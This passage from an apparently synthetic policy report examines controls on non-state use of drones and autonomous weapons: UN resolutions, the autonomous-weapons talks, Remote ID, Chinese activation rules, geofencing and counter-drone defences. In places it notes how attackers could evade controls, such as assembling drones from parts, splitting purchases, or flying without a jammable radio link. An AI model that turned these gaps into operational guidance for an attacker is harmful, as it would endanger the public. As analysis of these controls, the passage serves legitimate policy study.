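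The experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state that has not asked for help, and they may not tell a government which measures to put first, according to the Stimson Center. The resolution requires no sanctions, and governments disagree about what "appropriate" and "effective" mean in its text. A 2020 survey of the official contact points of 105 states received 34 replies, many describing difficulty with reporting or uncertainty about the contact point's role. The resolution has still had benefits. States have shared model laws, 47 have submitted voluntary action plans, and reporting makes ministries talk to one another.

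The table shows how far each instrument reaches. "Autonomy software" means a program supplied separately from a drone.

| Instrument | Commercial drone | Military drone | Autonomy software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | No | Armed models, with doubt over small ones | No |
| Resolution 1373 | If it counts as a weapon or as support for terrorists | Yes, if the recipient is a terrorist | Possibly, as support for terrorists |
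| Resolution 2370 | Yes, but mostly as encouragement | Yes, but mostly as encouragement | Not named |
| Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles | Yes, as advice | Yes, as advice | As advice, if part of a drone threat |
| Yemen and Libya embargoes | If it counts as military equipment | Yes | Possibly, as technical assistance |
| Resolution 1540 | Only with a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Same condition | Same condition |

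### Extending the model to AI-enabled weapons

Punzi proposes that the Security Council expand Resolution 1540 to cover AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for implementation. Punzi identifies two dangers: AI that controls the delivery of such a weapon, and AI that makes one easier to produce or itself does comparable harm. The resolution already covers an autonomous drone designed to deliver a chemical weapon. The proposal would clarify how the resolution treats AI, but the resolution would still not cover ordinary drones carrying ordinary explosives.

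The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that nobody can prevent the spread of software that turns a camera drone into an autonomous weapon, so controls have to act on the aircraft. He concedes that there is no obvious way to stop small numbers of home-made weapons. He thinks these would not differ much from the piloted drones that armed groups already have, except that remote assassination could become a greater problem.

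Russell's main concern is the conversion of civilian products into weapons in very large numbers. The number of pilots limits how many remotely piloted drones a small group can fly at once, but autonomous weapons remove that limit. He expects that specialised chips could eventually shrink them to a few centimetres, small enough for a million to fit in a shipping container. He therefore wants states to agree on measures against mass conversion. Manufacturers would check their customers, install geofencing and build in hardware kill switches, while intelligence agencies would watch for people stockpiling components or setting up assembly lines. Makers of remotely piloted weapons would keep the onboard processor separate from the firing circuit, so that a software change alone could not make the weapon autonomous.

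Russell cites as precedents the rules that limit private holdings of uranium and keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. The comparison is weaker for drones because few people have a reason to buy uranium, while farmers, surveyors and film crews buy drones. Russell mentions displays that use more than 3,000 drones at a time, so a large order is not suspicious by itself. Customer checks could separate an established display company from a new firm with no business history, but a careful buyer could split the order, as Islamic State's purchasing network did. Splitting becomes harder as the total grows, so the proposal would more plausibly stop someone from acquiring 10,000 drones than 20.

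A Council resolution could make such measures compulsory in every country, but it would first have to define which drones it covers. The phrase "specially designed" excludes converted civilian drones, while covering every drone that could carry a small explosive would include much of the civilian market. A workable text might make it a crime to arm a drone without state authority and require checks only on unusually large purchases. The criminal law would let police act before an attack even if the drone was easy to buy. Governments without the staff to inspect workshops would still struggle to enforce these rules, and the 1540 committee's experience suggests that the UN would mostly learn which laws countries had.

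A resolution would also need nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Even when the Council acted unanimously in 2004, it faced the objection, which India made forcefully, that 15 states were legislating for everyone else. The permanent members are now divided over autonomous weapons and Iran. A resolution limited to terrorists might still pass, since it could avoid restricting the members' own arsenals, but it would do little about the states that supply armed groups.

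### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text that includes a definition, which partly answers the objection that no definition exists. It is only a working definition, and SIPRI notes that the mandate for these talks left open whether any eventual instrument would be legally binding.

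The definition depends on what a system can do. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explains that a system's intended purpose and main function don't matter. A converted quadcopter could therefore qualify, which it could not under Resolution 1540. But the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology, so an unarmed drone with tracking software would not meet the definition. It would become an autonomous weapon only after someone armed it, possibly long after the sale.

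The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules on autonomous weapons midway through the convention's review conference in November, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference nevertheless ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so one state can block them. Russia refused the word "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared from the final text, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

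A treaty would affect non-state actors mainly through the obligations it places on states. Under the December 2025 draft, states were to refrain from transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war, and were required to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction. The draft did not mention terrorists or forbid transfers of autonomous weapons that can be used lawfully. States revised it in September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted, so these provisions may not survive in the same form.

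Russell wants a stricter treaty that would ban the manufacture of autonomous weapons, and this would leave fewer for armed groups to buy, capture or receive. Russell cites the Kargu-2 in Libya as an example of delivery to non-state actors, although the side that used it was fighting for the recognised government. A ban would bind only the states that joined, and armed groups could still make their own autonomous weapons by adding software to civilian drones.

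## Remote ID, geofencing and counter-drone systems

Once a group has a drone, the remaining controls act on it in flight. Remote ID and geofencing depend on equipment or software inside the drone, so they work only if the manufacturer installs it and the owner doesn't tamper with it. Counter-drone systems don't rely on anything installed in the drone, but someone must buy and staff them and have the legal power to use them.

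### What a drone broadcasts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its Remote ID rule, Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations, in January 2021. The rule covers drones that owners have to register, which leaves out recreational drones of 250 g or less. From take-off to shutdown, the drone must broadcast an identifying number, its position, altitude and speed, the time, and the position of the pilot's control station. It normally broadcasts over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and a nearby phone can pick up the signal. If the broadcast fails, *Subpart B—Operating Requirement*, in the online edition of the regulations (eCFR), requires the pilot to land as soon as practicable.

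Owners can comply in three ways:

- They can fly a drone with Remote ID built in.
- They can attach a module to an older drone and keep the drone in sight. According to FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021), a module broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's position.
- They can fly without a signal inside an area that the FAA has recognised for this purpose, at the request of a flying club or school.

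The FAA had also proposed that drones report over a network such as the mobile phone system, which would have let police follow them from a distance, but it dropped the proposal as too difficult. Pilots had to comply with the Remote ID rule from 16 September 2023, though the FAA held off penalising them until 16 March 2024. Since then, pilots who break the rule have risked fines and the loss of their certificates, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Ends Discretionary Enforcement Policy on Drone Remote Identification*.

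### From a signal to a name

The broadcast does not include the owner's name, so an officer who receives the number has to match it to the FAA's register. *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says that police sent each request to one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling. The agents typically answered within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this arrangement would significantly delay their response. State and local police also knew little about Remote ID.

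Most drone flights end long before such an answer arrives. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study, placed Remote ID receivers near several US airports and found that flights typically lasted less than 35 minutes. The receivers had a range of about ten miles at most, and the United States has no single network that combines their signals.

The FAA has since built a faster lookup tool, DiSCVR. An authorised user enters the drone's number and gets the registered owner's name, address and phone number. In *DiSCVR*, Zoldi describes campus police who used the tool to find a pilot's phone number, called him at home and confirmed that he had permission for a mapping flight. By March 2026 the tool was active at 25 of 78 planned fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. The Transportation Security Administration,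 which protects airports, had made about 10,000 queries.

The FAA says most police still reach DiSCVR through an intermediary. The Justice Department chose not to take part. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set a plan and timeline for releasing an app for officers. The department had expected to do so by August 2025, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

Remote ID can also help investigators after a flight. In February 2024, the ASSURE receivers recorded a drone hitting a skyscraper in Indianapolis and falling 658 feet in 8.3 seconds. The researchers identified the model, a DJI Mini 3, from its serial number. An attacker who flew an unmodified drone registered in their own name would leave the same kind of record.

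### What a missing signal means

In April 2025, FAA records listed Remote ID equipment for 50 percent of commercial registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones, or about 40 percent of the combined 871,000, according to ASSURE. The share of flights with Remote ID may be higher, because the register includes drones no longer flown, or lower, because it omits unregistered drones. In a smaller count of aircraft from four makers, Rupprecht Law's *Remote ID Compliance Research* found that 4,612, or 62 percent, appeared not to comply. The lawyer who did the count thinks many of their operators simply don't know the rules.

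The share of drones that broadcast Remote ID matters because police mainly use it to rule out harmless flights. Suppose 1,000 drones fly near a stadium over a season, and one of them is hostile and silent. Police would have about 400 silent drones to consider if 60 percent of the others broadcast, but about 51 if 95 percent did. Even then, a missing signal is only a reason to look more closely, since the drone may be exempt or its equipment may have failed.

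A Remote ID broadcast does not prove that a flight is harmless. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that a drone can transmit a false identity and that current rules do not fully address this.

Somebody who builds a drone from parts can leave out Remote ID. That breaks the law, but a fine will not deter someone already planning a bombing. The rule is therefore most useful against careless pilots. It helps against attackers mainly by reducing the number of other drones police have to check.

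### Activation and possession rules in China

China has gone further. Under standards in force since 1 May 2026, a new drone must not work until its owner has activated it, according to Xinhua's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025). The owner must first register under a verified name. The drone must then transmit its identity and position throughout the flight. It can do this over mobile networks, the option the FAA dropped, according to *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*, a paper submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

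Owners of older drones in China have 12 months to register them and 36 months to fit the equipment, or face fines of up to 20,000 yuan, according to Caixin Global's *China Mandates Real-Name Registration for Drones to Curb Illegal Flights* (2025). Many drones will therefore lack the full signal until 2029.

Beijing has stricter rules. The city banned drone sales in May but let owners keep registered drones, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing bans drone possession in the city after earlier moves to tighten rules* (2026). On 15 November it also banned possession across about 16,400 square kilometres, according to The Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026). The ban also covers core components and bringing drones into the city, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing municipality bans civilian drones from mid-November* (2026).

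Covering components closes a gap in the activation rule, which does not stop anyone from assembling a drone from parts. A possession ban also lets police act before a flight without proving what the owner intended. The ban burdens photographers and surveyors across the city, and after three weeks no evidence yet shows what it prevents. Neither measure would have stopped Islamic State from buying quadcopters through dealers in the Middle East, unless manufacturers had applied the same identity check to exported drones.

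### Geofencing

A drone with geofencing uses satellite navigation to check its position against a stored map of restricted areas. If the drone is in or near one, the software warns the pilot or blocks the flight. Fortune (2015) describes an early version from the market leader, DJI, in which users with verified accounts could unlock some areas themselves. DJI drones could not take off inside the strictest zones, and they slowed down and hovered if they reached the edge of one, according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

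DJI's restrictions over Iraq and Syria are the clearest case of geofencing against an armed group. In late February 2017, while Iraqi forces were fighting to retake Mosul, an analyst noticed that DJI had added no-fly zones over large parts of both countries. Two of them covered the whole city. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) cautioned that a skilled user might get around the software, that Islamic State built many of its drones from parts, and that the zones might also ground the Iraqi forces' drones.

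The attack record gives little sign that the zones worked. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, reports that the group's drone bombing peaked at between 60 and more than 100 attacks a month in spring 2017, after the zones appeared. In June a fighter near Raqqa said that drones bombed his unit 15 or 16 times a day. Reported sightings fell to seven in September, but by then the group had lost Mosul and was losing Raqqa. Rassler also cites a report that the group found ways around the restrictions, though it is unclear how well these worked. The zones may have slowed the group or deprived it of some drones, but they did not end the campaign.

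DJI has since stopped blocking flights in the United States. On 13 January 2025 it replaced its no-fly zones there with warnings based on FAA maps, after making a similar change in parts of Europe in 2024, as DJI (2025) announced. The company gave several reasons:

- Regulators hold the pilot responsible, and they had chosen Remote ID over compulsory geofencing.
- Pilots with instant FAA approval still had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone by hand, which also delayed emergency services.
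- DJI's maps did not always match the FAA's.

In a reply to critics, DJI said that there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, and that it had always meant geofencing to educate pilots, not to enforce the law.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed, citing "substantial evidence" that geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) also points out that drones under 250 g lost their geofencing even though their owners can switch Remote ID off. A DJI drone of that size damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, but this happened shortly before the change, so it is not evidence of the change's effect.

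Schulman has the better argument on accidental flights, because a block stops a pilot who ignores or misunderstands a warning. Removing the blocks sacrifices less protection against a determined attacker. It makes an attack slightly easier for someone with no technical skill, and may give police more accidental intrusions to check.

### Detecting, identifying and stopping a drone

Counter-drone crews first have to detect the aircraft. Radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes, but small, low-flying drones are easy to miss or to confuse with birds. A radio receiver can pick up the signals between drone and pilot, and can sometimes locate both. Cameras can show what the drone is carrying, but they need a clear view. Microphones pick up motor and propeller sounds at fairly short range, but city noise can drown them out.

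The crew then decides whose drone it is, using Remote ID if the drone is broadcasting it. If the drone is hostile, the crew can jam its control link, which makes many consumer drones hover, land or fly home. The crew can also jam satellite navigation or transmit false navigation signals, which may send the drone off course. Or they can intercept it with bullets, nets, missiles, another drone, a laser or a burst of microwaves.

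A drone that needs no control link weakens this defence because there is no link to hear or to jam.

| Method | Drone with a pilot on a radio link | Drone with no radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, cameras, microphones | Can detect it | Can detect it |
| Radio receiver | Can detect it and may locate the pilot | Detects it only if it transmits something else |
| Jamming the control link | Often effective | No effect |
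| Jamming or falsifying satellite navigation | Can send it off course | Can work if it relies on satellite navigation |
| Physical interception, lasers, microwaves | Can work | Can work |

A drone does not have to be an autonomous weapon to fly without a radio link. Some armed groups already send drones to pre-set places this way, and in Ukraine both sides also steer drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps a pilot in control with no radio link to jam. If a drone's software takes over the aiming only for the last stretch of the flight, defenders can still detect and jam its radio link before then, but a jammer that reaches only a short distance around the target acts too late.

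The methods that still work tend to be more expensive or riskier. A machine gun that protects a desert base is dangerous in a city, where bullets and wreckage fall on people. Defenders can also act before take-off. *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones* (Brown, Askonas and Allen, 2020) argues that killing the Islamic State's skilled builders, trainers and pilots was essential to the American defence because the group could not easily replace them. More automation would reduce the need for pilots, but somebody would still have to build the drones.

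### Large attacks

Even a good defence can fail against many drones at once. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all ten drones in an attack is then about 35 percent (0.9^10). For 50 drones, the chance is about 0.5 percent, and on average five get through. To have an even chance of stopping all 50, the defence would need about a 98.6 percent chance of stopping each one.

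If a second layer stops 90 percent of the drones that pass the first, an average of 1 percent of all drones get through, and the chance of stopping all 50 rises to about 60 percent.

In practice, the outcomes for the drones are correlated. A jammer that works against one drone will probably work against 49 others of the same model, and if it fails against one it may fail against all of them. In the extreme case, the defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping all 50 and a 10 percent chance of stopping none. Crews also have limited ammunition and attention, so the probability of stopping each drone falls as the attack grows. Layers of defence that share a radar can also fail together.

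Armed groups have already flown several drones at once. In early 2017, Islamic State flew about 70 drones in 24 hours against Iraqi forces, with 12 overhead at one point, according to a US general whom Rassler quotes. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* reports that states now launch much larger salvoes to overwhelm air defences, and that some are planning layered "drone walls" in response.

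Intercepting a drone can also cost far more than the drone itself. Brown and colleagues recall General David Perkins's warning in 2017 that nobody can keep shooting down $200 drones with $3 million missiles. At those prices, stopping 50 drones with one missile each would cost the defender $150 million, while the drones would cost the attacker $10,000. A missile may still be worth firing if it saves lives, but the defender could run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. Jamming costs little per use, and Ukraine now uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

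### Trials and combat experience

American forces engaged Islamic State's drones hundreds of times between 2016 and 2018, and a military spokesperson reported "an overwhelming success rate" in repelling them. By December 2020 the group's drones had not directly killed any American soldiers, according to Brown and colleagues. Iraqi forces suffered much more, losing at least 56 vehicles, with more than 100 soldiers killed or wounded.

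The article credits early training and layered defences. By the end of 2015, almost all US soldiers deploying to Iraq had learned to recognise drones. No single system was enough, so advisers then linked military radars, commercial jammers and modified air-defence weapons that were not designed to work together.

The evidence is limited because all three authors worked for the Army unit whose work they praise, and the spokesperson gave no figure for the success rate. Iraqi troops also did much of the front-line fighting, so the difference in losses does not measure the effect of the equipment alone.

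Trials elsewhere also favour combinations of systems. In September 2021, Interpol tested 17 counter-drone systems over three days at Oslo's main airport while it remained open, and concluded that no single product met every need. In June 2024, a US military office tested several companies' systems in Arizona against attacks by up to 50 drones of varying size and speed, coming from different directions. Colonel Michael Parent, who helped lead the trial, said that no single system could defeat such an attack. The military did not publish interception rates, so the trial cannot show whether 0.9 is realistic.

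In January 2024, a single drone killed three US soldiers and injured more than 40 other people at Tower 22, their base in Jordan. Early reports said the defenders had confused it with an American drone returning to base, but an initial military assessment later found that they had not detected it, possibly because it flew too low. The base reportedly had electronic equipment for disabling drones but no weapons to shoot them down, and neither would have helped if nobody detected the drone in time.

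### Police powers in the United States

Until December 2025, only a few federal departments could legally disable a drone. State and local police who tried risked breaking laws on wiretapping, radio jamming and the destruction of aircraft. Yet local police were expected to arrive first under response plans for drones near airports, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024).

The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence law, now lets state and local police stop a drone that poses a credible threat to places such as stadiums, prisons and critical infrastructure. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only approved equipment.

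The football World Cup in June and July 2026 was the first very large event under the new law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had awarded $250 million for counter-drone work to the 11 US host states and the Washington area, and the FBI trained police at a new centre in Alabama. The funding and training show only preparation, and even a tournament without an attack would be weak evidence that the defences worked.

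Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, have long objected that counter-drone powers let officers intercept a drone's signals without a warrant and could be used to ground journalists' drones filming a protest. Supporters reply that the law requires a credible threat and normally limits the storage of intercepted signals to 180 days. These rules protect the intercepted signals better than they protect the flight, because officers decide on the spot whether a threat is credible and a court can review the decision only afterwards. A quick check in DiSCVR could show officers that a drone belongs to a news crew.

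Jamming and false navigation signals can also affect crewed aircraft. In March 2025, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received false collision warnings, which Senator Ted Cruz blamed on counter-drone testing by the Secret Service and the Navy. The main safeguard is coordination with the FAA, which introduced a form for this in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA's New Form for Counter-Drone Law Enforcement Coordination* (2026). Cruz said the agencies had gone ahead with the Washington tests despite an FAA warning about interference.
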